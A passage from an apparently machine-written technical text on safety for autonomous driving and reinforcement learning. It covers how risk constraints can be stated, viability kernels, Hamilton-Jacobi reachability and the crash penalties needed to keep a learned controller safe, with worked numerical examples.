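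Engineers still have a good reason to prefer weights. A planner with three ranks has to solve four optimisation problems for each command, one per rank and one for performance, while a weighted sum needs only one. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) works out which weights give the same plan as the ranking when the problem is convex, meaning roughly that an optimiser can't get stuck on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. The paper then tests the common practice of weighting safety, law and comfort in the ratio 100:10:1.

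In nine of eleven classes of driving scenario, the calculated weights were nearly equal. Where the comfort weight made a difference, it had to be at least about 89, but the usual practice of spacing weights widely set it to 10. That is too low because comfort, though ranked below law, must still outrank performance. No single set of weights kept the weighted sum consistent with this ranking through a whole simulated drive, and the typical set already contradicted it at the next sampled moment.

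Strict ranking has a serious fault of its own. If collision risk comes first, the smallest reduction in that risk justifies any delay, and the car never leaves its parking space. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, repairs this by giving each rule a measure of risk ρ and a threshold γ, and by counting only the excess:

$$\max\{\rho(r) - \gamma,\ 0\}$$

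All options below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, so the choice among them depends on the lower-ranked rules. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a learned driving policy with the same structure, in which each of four ranked goals has a threshold. With this structure, the designer has to choose both the measure and the threshold.

### Five ways to state a limit

For the same half-metre clearance from the obstacle, *g*(*s*) = 0.5 − *d*. Let *V* be the set of states where *g* is positive, meaning the car is too close, and let a trip last *N* steps. If *V* is the failure set, the formulas below express limits on collisions.

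A *robust constraint* must hold at every step for every disturbance *w* in a bounded set *W*:

$$g(s_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } t \le N \text{ and all } w_0,\dots,w_{N-1} \in W$$

A worst-case constraint involves no probabilities. Suppose the car's speed reading is 20 m/s but may be off by up to 0.5 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by between 5 and 7 m/s². In the worst case, the car is travelling at 20.5 m/s and slows at 5 m/s², so it needs 42 m to stop instead of 33 m. A controller that always keeps 42 m for braking, plus the required half metre, satisfies the constraint.

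A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a violation to δ. For a whole trip,

$$P(s_t \in V \text{ for some } t \le N) \le \delta$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this a joint chance constraint. Brunke and colleagues' version limits the probability of a violation at each step separately, which is a much weaker requirement for the same δ.

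A *constrained Markov decision process* limits the expected number of violations. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the usual reinforcement learning setting of states, actions, random transitions and rewards. The constrained version keeps a second account beside the reward *R*:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N} R(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N} \mathbf{1}(s_t \in V)\right] \le \xi$$

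The symbol **1** equals one when the state is in *V* and zero otherwise. A designer can replace it with a graded cost, such as the number of centimetres by which the car is too close. Wachi and colleagues say this form is popular because it resembles the reward, so existing training algorithms can handle both.

A *peak-cost constraint* limits the worst moment. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require

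$$\max_{s \text{ reachable under } \pi} g(s) \le b$$

where a state is reachable if the policy has any chance at all of arriving there. The number of violations and their duration do not matter, only the largest one. For computation, they replace this maximum with a formula that averages over the possible next states. The two agree when the dynamics are deterministic, but with random dynamics the average can hide a rare, large violation.

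*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean of the worst outcomes. If *Z* is the total harm on a trip and α is 0.99, it is the average of *Z* over the worst 1 percent of trips:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\beta}\left\{\beta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\beta,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best β is the *value at risk*, the harm that a trip exceeds with probability 1 − α. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler, related constraint that fixes β in advance and limits the expected excess over it.

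### Same average, different trips

Two policies can agree on one measure of violations and differ widely on others. Suppose policy C violates the required clearance in 10 percent of its trips, once per trip, coming 0.4 m too close. Policy D violates it in only 1 percent of its trips, but ten times in each, by 0.1 m each time. Both average 0.1 violations per trip, but C has violations in ten times as many trips and comes four times as far inside the required clearance.

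| Measure | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations per trip | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trips without a violation | 90% | 99% |
| Mean violations in the worst 1% of trips | 1 | 10 |
| Largest shortfall in clearance | 0.4 m | 0.1 m |

C and D both meet a limit of 0.1 in a constrained Markov decision process. Only D meets a chance constraint of 5 percent per trip or a peak limit of 0.2 m. Only C meets a limit of five on the mean number of violations in the worst 1 percent of trips. Neither meets a robust constraint if the set *W* includes the disturbances that cause the violations.

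*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which the average is even less informative. Each time a machine takes a certain action, it gains one unit of reward and incurs one unit of damage. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy takes the action five times and stops. If only the expected damage is limited to 5, the paper's optimal policy repeats the action with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but with the second, a third of runs end with more than 5 units of damage and 13 percent with more than 10.

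The probability of any violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. A designer who wants at most 1 percent of trips to contain a violation can therefore guarantee this by setting ξ to 0.01, but that would reject policy D, which meets the 1 percent limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that, with a suitable cost, the limit on the expectation implies the limit on the probability, but the two are not equivalent.

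If a collision ends the trip, a trip can contain at most one, so the expected number of collisions equals the probability of a collision. A constrained Markov decision process that limits the expected number therefore also limits the probability, which is what the designer cares about.

This agreement no longer holds when violations are discounted, and many formulations, including the one Wachi and colleagues give, discount violations as well as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a crash after one minute counts as 0.0024 of a crash. A policy could crash at that point in 41 percent of its trips and still satisfy a limit of 0.001 on expected discounted crashes per trip.

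### Slowing down for pedestrians

The choice of measure can also change which of two actions looks safer. Wongpiromsarn describes a car travelling at 15 m/s with pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. The car can keep going, slow gently at 1 m/s², brake to a stop at 4.5 m/s², or keep its speed and move 1 m sideways out of its lane. One time in 1,000, a pedestrian steps out whatever the car does. If the car slows gently, a pedestrian takes this as an invitation to cross another nine times in 1,000, which raises the chance of a collision from 0.001 to 0.01. Stopping or moving over always avoids a collision.

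The harm is the squared speed at impact, which is 225 if the car keeps going and 175 if it slows. Keeping going looks safer on expected harm, at 0.225 against 1.75, but slowing looks safer on the worst case. CVaR can favour either action, depending on the share of worst outcomes it averages. Keeping going averages 22.5 over the worst 1 percent of outcomes and slowing averages 175, but the averages over the worst 0.1 percent are 225 and 175.

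The threshold matters just as much. If the designer accepts a collision probability of 0.001, the car keeps going at full speed, because that breaks no other rule. With any stricter limit, it must stop or move over, depending on the tolerance for lane keeping. Moving over carries no risk only because the example has no oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

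### From risk per step to risk per trip

A limit that sounds strict for one step can be very loose for a trip. Suppose the car runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 at every step. Ten minutes at ten steps a second make 6,000 steps. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{6000} \approx 0.45$$

Keeping the whole trip to a risk of 1 in 10,000 would take a limit of about 1 in 60 million per step.

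Independence is a strong assumption, since a dirty sensor or a wet road lasts for many steps. The risk per trip is 1 in 10,000 if each trip fails either at every step or at none, and 60 percent if no trip has more than one failure. A limit per step allows any risk per trip between these figures, so the designer should set the limit for a trip, or for an hour of driving, and derive the limit per step from it.

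The meaning of a probability limit also depends on which event it covers. *Decision-theoretic MPC* (Taş, Brusius and Stiller, 2023) puts a chance constraint on where the car would stop if it had to brake fully. The car seldom has to brake fully, so the risk of an actual collision is far lower than compounding that limit over 6,000 repetitions would suggest.

### Why unbounded noise rules out zero risk

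Taş and colleagues model errors in position, speed and deceleration as Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. If these errors have standard deviations σ*ₛ*, σ*ᵥ* and σ*ₐ*, the stopping point has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + (T\sigma_v)^2 + (D\sigma_a/a)^2}$$

where *a* is the braking deceleration, *T* = *v*/*a* is the time the car takes to stop and *D* = *v*²/(2*a*) is the distance it covers while stopping. To keep the risk of overrunning at δ, the car must add a margin to its expected stopping distance, equal to σ times the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability δ.

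If the car brakes from 20 m/s at 6 m/s², and the errors in distance, speed and deceleration have standard deviations of 0.5 m, 0.3 m/s and 0.3 m/s², then σ is about 2 m. A risk of 1 in 100 needs a margin of 4.7 m, 1 in a million needs 9.5 m, and 1 in a billion needs 12 m. Each further tenfold reduction in risk adds little to the margin, but the margin grows without limit as δ goes to zero, because a Gaussian error has some probability of exceeding any finite distance.

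Driving for longer makes this worse. If every step carries at least some fixed risk, however small, the chance of avoiding failure shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, so the car cannot avoid failure for ever with probability one.

The margin is infinite partly because the bell curve gives a tiny probability even to brakes that speed the car up. Real braking has physical bounds, so a designer can replace the bell curve with a bounded set *W*, but the guarantee then covers only that set. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, 42 m is enough if the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s². If wet leaves allow only 4 m/s², the car would still be moving at 8 m/s when it reached the obstacle.

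### Is any positive limit acceptable for collisions?

Researchers disagree on whether a designer may accept any stated probability of collision. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue that a single large violation can be catastrophic even when the total is small. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* argues for limits that hold with probability one, because a policy that is safe on average can still do great damage when it runs. Jiang and colleagues recommend worst-case limits wherever a violation is strictly forbidden, though their example is an electric car running out of charge rather than a collision.

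Another argument for a limit of zero is that an optimiser uses up whatever risk it is allowed. In the pedestrian example, a car with a limit of 0.001 drives on at full speed, although moving over by 1 m would have removed the risk entirely. Small risks also add up across a fleet. If the risk of a collision is one in a million per trip, 10,000 cars that each make ten trips a day would have a collision every ten days on average.

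Taş and colleagues, however, argue that absolute safety is impossible under uncertainty, so a planner can only keep the risk low. If errors are Gaussian, a risk limit of zero rules out every way of driving towards an obstacle. Wongpiromsarn adds that an explicit threshold helps a company explain its choices to regulators.

Much of this dispute comes from different models of the disturbances. If the disturbances stay within a bounded set, a collision probability of zero is achievable, often with an acceptable loss of performance. In the braking example, it requires 9 m of extra distance. Disturbances outside the set carry some risk, and declining to specify an acceptable level does not reduce it. A designer can therefore require that no disturbance in a stated set causes a collision, and separately limit the probability per trip that a disturbance falls outside the set.

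The objection that an optimiser uses up its allowance still applies to that second limit, because reducing risk further below the threshold brings "no additional preference" (Wongpiromsarn, 2026, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*). A designer can restore a preference for lower risk by adding a rule that minimises the remaining collision risk, ranked below lane keeping but above traffic flow and comfort. In the pedestrian example, with a 1 m tolerance on lane keeping, the car would then move over.

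## Finding the states from which a collision can still be avoided

A rule that only forbids touching the obstacle takes effect too late. At 20 m/s, the car needs 33.3 m to stop. If the obstacle is 30 m away, the car has not yet broken the rule, but even under full braking it will hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s after another 2.3 seconds, or 22 commands. A command that breaks no constraint now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

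Checking only one step ahead hardly helps. The car travels 2 m between commands, so this check would let it hold its speed as long as the obstacle was more than 2 m away.

### Safe sets and the viability kernel

Whether the car can avoid the obstacle depends on both its distance *d* from the obstacle and its speed *v*. With braking of 6 m/s², the car can stop in *v*²/12 metres, so it can avoid the obstacle exactly when *d* > *v*²/12. The states that meet this condition form a *safe set*. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe set as one that contains no failure states and in which, from every state, some sequence of commands keeps the system in the set. If the commands can do so for ever, the set is *control invariant*. The set is *forward invariant* under a particular policy if a system that starts in the set and follows that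 policy never leaves it.

A set of states may not be invariant even if the car can stop in time from every state in it. One example is the set of all states with the obstacle more than 10 m away and a speed of at most 10 m/s. The car needs at most 8.3 m to stop, but from 10.1 m away at 10 m/s it leaves the set within a tenth of a second whatever it does, so a controller required to stay inside the set would have no permitted command. Other sets are invariant but smaller than necessary. The states from which braking at 3 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision form a safe set, but it requires a distance of 66.7 m at 20 m/s, which excludes states from which the car could still stop by braking harder.

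If two sets are safe, so is their union, because the car can stay in whichever of the two it starts in. There is therefore a largest safe set, called the viability kernel. For this car, it is *d* > *v*²/12.

To confirm that a set is invariant, an engineer does not have to try every trajectory. Under mild technical conditions, Nagumo's theorem says that it is enough to check the boundary: at each boundary state, some command must move the system along the boundary or inwards. For the car, the spare distance is *h* = *d* − *v*²/12, and it changes at the rate

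$$\dot h = -v - \frac{v}{6}\,a = -v\left(1 + \frac{a}{6}\right)$$

On the boundary this rate must not be negative, so the only command permitted for a moving car is full braking, *a* = −6. If the car could brake at only 5 m/s², the highest possible rate would be −*v*/6, which is negative, so the set would not be safe.

Real brakes don't deliver a constant deceleration, and the obstacle may be another car. Wang, Li and Sifakis (2020), in *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles*, cover both cases with a short proof by induction. Let *F* be the free distance ahead and *B*(*v*) the distance the car needs to stop from speed *v*, which may come from measurements. Suppose that *F* is at least *B* at the start, and that from each moment to the next

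$$F_t - F_{t+1} \le B(v_t) - B(v_{t+1})$$

The free distance then never shrinks by more than the braking distance does, so *F* stays at least as large as *B*. A braking car satisfies the condition if the obstacle is stationary or moving in the same direction, but may not if the obstacle is coming towards the car.

The same paper shows that a car can stay safe without driving overly cautiously. A car travelling at 20 m/s with 50 m of free road ahead can accelerate at 2 m/s² for 12.5 m, reaching 21.2 m/s, and still stop in the remaining 37.5 m. This assumes the car can switch from accelerating to braking at exactly the right moment.

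### A formally verified distance

A controller that issues commands at intervals can't choose that moment freely. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, worked out how much distance the interval costs. Let *b* be the braking deceleration, *A* the maximum acceleration and *T* the longest time between decisions. A robot at speed *v* may accelerate only if its distance from the nearest obstacle satisfies

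$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}T^2 + T v\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary stopping distance. The second is the extra distance needed in the worst case, where the robot accelerates fully until its next decision and then has to brake from the higher speed. With *v* = 20, *b* = 6, *A* = 2 and *T* = 0.1, the car covers 2.01 m before the next decision and reaches 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 34.0 m to stop, for a total of 36.0 m. When the obstacle is between 33.3 and 36.0 m away, the car is still in the viability kernel, but this controller may only brake.

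Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot obeying this rule never hits a stationary obstacle. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proof covers any number of decisions, motion along curves and straight lines, and every value of the four quantities, so an engineer can insert pessimistic values. With the speed error and weak brakes from the earlier example (20.5 m/s and 5 m/s²), the rule gives a distance of 44.9 m, compared with 42 m when the car brakes at once.

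The proof holds only while the brakes, sensors and timing stay within the assumed limits, so Mitsch and colleagues add a run-time monitor. It compares the observed motion with the model and triggers a fail-safe action, such as stopping, when the two don't match.

### Moving obstacles and passive safety

The goal has to change when obstacles can move, because a stationary car cannot stop someone from driving into it. If every contact counted as failure and obstacles could move at will, a faster obstacle could catch the car from anywhere, and the viability kernel would be empty. *Passive safety* is a weaker goal, which requires only that the vehicle already be at rest if a collision happens. The failure set then contains only contact that occurs while the vehicle is moving.

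To guarantee this, the robot has to allow for an obstacle that comes straight at it until it has stopped. If the obstacle moves at up to *v*ₒ, the required distance becomes

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{v_o v}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}T^2 + T(v+v_o)\right)$$

In the example, the car takes up to 3.47 seconds to react and stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 5.2 m in that time, which raises the distance the car needs from 36.0 to 41.2 m. Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot obeying this rule is passively safe, however often the obstacle changes direction. They also proved a less cautious version of the rule, which uses the acceleration the robot is about to choose instead of the maximum. Under this version, a car that holds its speed needs 40.5 m.

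The distance grows quickly with the obstacle's speed. If other vehicles may travel at 20 m/s in any direction, the car needs to stay 105 m from each of them, even one ahead driving the same way, which would make driving in traffic impossible. In structured settings such as roads, the designer has to assume more about what others will do, for example that the car ahead will not suddenly reverse.

Passive safety also allows a car to stop across the path of a cyclist who can't brake in time. *Passive friendly safety* therefore adds room for the other party to react and stop. For a pedestrian who takes one second to react and then slows at 1.5 m/s², this adds 2.25 m, for a total of 43.5 m. A third variant, *passive orientation safety*, makes the robot responsible only for obstacles within its field of view, but the robot must always be able to stop within the area it can see. Without some limit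 on its responsibility, a robot with something close behind it would have to stop, even though driving on would take it out of danger.

A robot that never moves satisfies all of these requirements, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a robot following their rules can still make progress. For instance, it can reach a waypoint, and it can cross an intersection if the other vehicle keeps moving and does not block the way for ever.

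### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A car can also avoid a collision by steering. At 20 m/s, a car that can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s² can move 2 m sideways and straighten up within about 23 m of road. If the next lane is empty, the state with an obstacle at 30 m therefore belongs to the viability kernel after all. Once steering is included, the kernel depends on sideways position and heading as well as distance and speed, and its boundary no longer has a simple formula.

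*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a general method for computing the kernel from a model of the dynamics. It starts with a function ℓ(*s*) that gives the distance from state *s* to the failure set, negative inside it. The value of a state is the smallest distance that occurs along a trajectory, if the controller chooses its commands to make that smallest distance as large as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_{\text{commands}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

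This minimum over time replaces the sum in an average cost. If the distance ever reaches zero, the value is at most zero, however well the rest of the trip goes. The viability kernel is the set of states with a value above zero.

For the car on a straight road, the best plan is to brake fully. The distance is smallest when the car stops, so *V* = *d* − *v*²/12. At 30 m and 20 m/s, *V* is −3.3, which means the car needs another 3.3 m of road to stop in time.

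When the best plan isn't obvious, the value can be found by working backwards in time. Let *V*(*s*, *t*) be the value when only the next *t* seconds count, and let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the rate at which the state changes under action *a*. The value then solves

$$\min\left\{-\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_a \nabla V \cdot f(s,a),\ \ \ell(s) - V\right\} = 0, \qquad V(s,0) = \ell(s)$$

The second term keeps the value from exceeding the present distance. Where the closest approach is still to come, the first term is zero and carries the value back from later states to earlier ones. For many systems *V* stops changing once *t* is long enough, so the time derivative drops out. The car's formula satisfies the resulting equation because the maximum in the first term is the rate calculated above for the spare distance, which is zero under full braking, and the second term is *v*²/12, which is never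 negative.

The method can also handle disturbances. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system out of the failure set and the disturbance tries to push it in. The disturbance may respond to each command as the controller gives it. The guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance, so the calculation treats wind and wet leaves as opponents even though they do not plan against the car. In the earlier example, where the brakes deliver between 5 and 7 m/s², the worst case is 5 m/s² and the value becomes *d* − *v*²/10.

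### A small grid

In discrete time, the whole method comes down to one update, where *s*′ is the state that follows *s* under action *a*:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

Suppose a car moves *v* cells per step and can then change its speed by one, up to a maximum of 3. The distance to the obstacle is *d* cells, and any state with the car at or past the obstacle has a value of zero. The calculation starts each state's value at its current distance, *d*, then applies the update to all states repeatedly until no value changes.

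For a car 6 cells away at speed 3, the starting value is 6. The best command is to brake, which leads to a distance of 3 at speed 2, then 1 at speed 1, then 0. The first update therefore lowers the value to 3, the second to 1 and the third to 0. One cell further back, the values are 7, 4, 2 and 1, and further updates leave the 1 unchanged. The final values are:

| Speed | *d* = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
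|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

None of these 32 states is a collision, but in the ten with a value of zero, the car can no longer avoid one. The table also shows which commands are still safe. At distance 8 and speed 2, the car can safely brake, which leads to a value of 5, or hold its speed, which leads to a value of 3. Accelerating is unsafe because it leads to distance 6 at speed 3, where the value is zero. A run-time component can use such a table to reject unsafe commands. Control barrier functions, another way of defining a safe set, serve the same purpose.

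### Why the grid becomes too large

A grid with 100 points for each state variable has 10,000 points for two variables, 100 million for four and a trillion for six, so each added variable multiplies the work by 100. Wang, Cohen and colleagues use a simplified car with five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Including another moving car adds more variables. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024), engineers have used the grid method in practice on systems with at most six variables.

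Faster hardware raises this limit only slightly. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that takes 16 milliseconds to solve a pursuit problem with four variables and 31 grid points per variable. With 51 points per variable, it takes 222 milliseconds, which is too long for a controller that issues ten commands a second. Weekly and Bayen state that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

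Fast computation is still useful because a kernel computed in advance can go out of date. If rain reduces the car's braking to 4 m/s², the boundary at 20 m/s moves from 33 to 50 m, and a stored table would permit states from which the car can't stop in time. A solver that runs in milliseconds can recompute the table while the car is driving.

The results also depend on numerical details. With default settings, the unsafe set that Weekly and Bayen computed for the pursuit problem was about 7 percent smaller than the one from an established solver. Two choices, one of them about how to treat the edge of the grid, explained nearly all of the difference. Once the settings matched, the two results agreed to within 0.6 percent. On a problem with three variables, they differed by 0.04 percent. Because a grid solution only approximates the exact guarantee that the equation gives, an engineer needs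 a margin for the error.

Researchers can sometimes split a large system into smaller ones. Bansal and colleagues describe such a split for a quadrotor with ten variables. When an exact split is impossible, they treat some variables as disturbances, which keeps the guarantee but makes the safe set smaller.

### Look-ahead tests on scale racing cars

A method that needs less computation is to check only the command the controller has just proposed. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) did this on one-tenth-scale racing cars in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. Their program assumed that the car would hold that command for one second. It then had 25 milliseconds to compute a set of boxes containing every position the car could reach, given the uncertainty in the model. If a box overlapped a wall, a cone or the predicted path of another car, a backup controller took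 over.

Three driving controllers were tested in simulation at speeds of 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, with five one-minute runs in each of 36 set-ups. The check reduced the number of runs with a collision from 81 to 22 out of 180. The number fell from 34 to none out of 60 for a controller that followed the centre line, and from 41 to 12 for a neural network that steered from camera images.

The third controller, which steers towards the widest gap, collided more often with the check, 10 times instead of 6. At 0.5 m/s in the races with the fewest cars, its collision rate rose from 0 to 100 percent. The backup controller may be the cause. Nobody had verified it, and it drove at no more than 0.3 m/s while the opponents drove at 0.5 m/s. Switching to a backup prevents a collision only if the backup can avoid one from the state in which it takes over.

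Unlike Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, this method shows only whether a command would cause a collision if the car held it for a second, not whether the car could still avoid one afterwards. Musau and colleagues chose one second partly because their cars could stop in about that time. If a full-size car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 30 m away, the check would find no collision from holding that speed, because the car covers only 20 m in a second, even though it can no longer stop in time. Planners that look only a limited distance ahead have the same problem and commonly add a condition on the last state of the plan to address it.

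Looking further ahead removed the remaining collisions, but the backup controller drove much more of the time. It also drove more when the researchers accounted for uncertainty. When they allowed for errors of 45 percent in the model's parameters, the neural network's share of the driving fell from 80 to 38 percent. When the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, the share fell below 2 percent.

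### Learning the value function

A neural network can approximate *V* without a grid. Reinforcement learning can train it, but the standard algorithms add up rewards, whereas reachability takes a minimum. Changing the update is easy, but making it converge is harder. Suppose a stationary car is 5 cells from the obstacle. The correct value is 5, because the car can stay put. The update takes the smaller of 5 and the highest current estimate among the states the car can reach next, which include its present state. If the network's estimate starts at 2 there and no higher in the neighbouring states, the update will keep returning 2. The grid method avoids this by starting every state's value at its present distance from the obstacle.

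*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Fisac and colleagues (2019) with the usual solution, a discount factor γ. Without disturbances, the update is

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

Each update now reduces any error to at most γ times its previous size, so the values converge from any starting point. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves this for a version with worst-case disturbances and notes that the solution approaches the original one as γ approaches 1.

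For any smaller γ, the values are too optimistic because part of each comes from the present distance. In the grid above, a collision is unavoidable from the state at distance 6 and speed 3, whose true value is 0. Its value is 0.95 with γ = 0.9 and 0.10 with γ = 0.99, so a controller that treated every positive value as safe would enter it. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted update, designed to keep the boundary between safe and unsafe states at a value of zero, and reports close agreement with conventional solutions in its experiments.

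Learned value functions can handle inputs with far too many dimensions for a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trained a safety filter for scale racing cars on observations with more than 16,000 dimensions. The filter worked on tracks that were not used in training and, in real time, on a physical car. This is good evidence that the method can work, but it does not prove that every state with a positive value is safe.

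If a network labels a safe state unsafe, the car is merely too cautious, but if it labels an unsafe state safe, the car may enter a state from which it can't avoid a collision. *ConDR* (2026) builds on DeepReach, an earlier neural method, and trains the network to overestimate the unsafe set, so that its errors are mainly on the cautious side. This training doesn't guarantee that the network overestimates the unsafe set everywhere, so *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) holds that a learned safe set needs formal verification before anyone relies on it. Searching for counterexamples during training helps, but in a system with many variables each search may cover only a small part of the region where the network is wrong.

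## When a penalty in the cost is enough

Computing a safe set requires a model of the dynamics and a lot of work. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a designer can skip this step by adding a large penalty for failure to the cost and letting the optimiser find which states to avoid. The result requires bounded rewards, deterministic dynamics and a limit *T* on the number of steps between leaving the viability kernel and failing. Some finite penalty, and any larger one, then ensures that every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the kernel. These policies also achieve the highest return possible for a safe policy.

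The car meets the condition on *T*. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) prove a similar theorem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* and illustrate it with a braking car. If the car can no longer avoid a collision, the collision must happen within the time the car would need to stop. At 20 m/s, stopping takes 3.3 seconds, or 34 commands.

### Why a finite penalty suffices

Suppose the car is in the kernel and can choose between an action that keeps it there and one that takes it out. If it leaves, it will fail within *T* steps. Until then it can collect at most the highest available reward at each step, and the penalty *p* counts for at least γ^*T* *p* after discounting. The value of leaving therefore falls without limit as *p* grows. The value of staying has a lower bound that doesn't depend on *p*, because a safe policy never incurs the penalty, so leaving is always worse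 once *p* is above some threshold.

An optimal policy then never leaves the kernel, so it never incurs the penalty. It maximises the original return among safe policies, which is exactly the constrained problem. A larger penalty lowers the value only of policies that fail.

The threshold in discrete time is

$$p^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

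Here *R*_out is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, *R*_leave is the highest reward for any step that starts or ends outside it, and *R*_stay is the lowest reward for a step that stays inside. *V*_min is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any state in the kernel.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let the lowest safe value be 0, and let failure come within 20 steps, as it would for a car that never exceeds 12 m/s. With γ = 0.9, leaving the kernel earns at most 1 at once and 8.0 afterwards, and the penalty subtracts at least 0.109*p*. Staying earns at least 0. The two are equal at *p* = 82. The same calculation for other discount factors, and for a car that drives at up to 20 m/s, gives these sufficient penalties:

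| Discount factor | Failure within 20 steps | Failure within 34 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 25 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 82 | 390 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 million | 69 billion |

A large enough crash penalty can in theory make a short-sighted controller safe, but this is hardly practical. With a discount factor of 0.5, a crash 20 steps ahead counts for about a millionth of its penalty, so the penalty has to be millions of times larger than the reward for one step.

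### Ways to lower the threshold

The designer can choose a discount factor closer to 1, but this can backfire if every time step adds to the cost. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1 instead of earning a reward, and the car may have to wait behind an obstacle forever. A crash ends the trip, so it also ends the waiting costs. For failure within 20 steps, the formula now gives 91 at γ = 0.9, 124 at 0.99 and about 1,020 at 0.999, because a higher discount factor gives more weight to future waiting costs.

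Massiani and colleagues show the same effect with a robot on a shelf. The cost per unit of time is 1 while the robot is on the shelf, −1 while it is falling off, and 0 once it reaches the far end. The fall lasts one unit of time. In this example, their continuous-time formula gives the smallest penalty that works, which is 27 for a planning horizon of a quarter of a unit, 4.4 for one unit and 5.4 for ten.

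Penalising an event before the collision also helps. If the designer knows the kernel, the trip can end with a penalty as soon as the car leaves it. *T* is then zero, and the threshold at γ = 0.5 drops to 3, from 4.2 million. But this requires computing the kernel, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. A designer who knows the kernel only roughly could still penalise some states from which a collision is clearly unavoidable, such as being 20 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s.

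The penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. In another example from the same paper, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If the only reward is 1 for being at rest at the target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If the satellite gets 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, it can still collect rewards after failure has become unavoidable, and the penalty has to be 111. If it instead loses reward for moving fast and for using its thruster, some safe states look worse than states where failure is unavoidable, and the penalty has to be 136.

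The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a much lower one may also work. This helps explain how policies trained on the lenient driving rewards described earlier can still learn to avoid most collisions.

*T* may be infinite in some models. A pole balanced almost upright can take arbitrarily long to fall, and in one common model of a walking robot, there are states from which the robot is certain to fall but only after infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues consider this an artefact of the model. In numerical studies of walking, a robot that can avoid a fall can also stop within two steps. The designer can therefore assume that *T* is finite, but has to justify the assumption by observing the machine.

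### Linear and quadratic penalties

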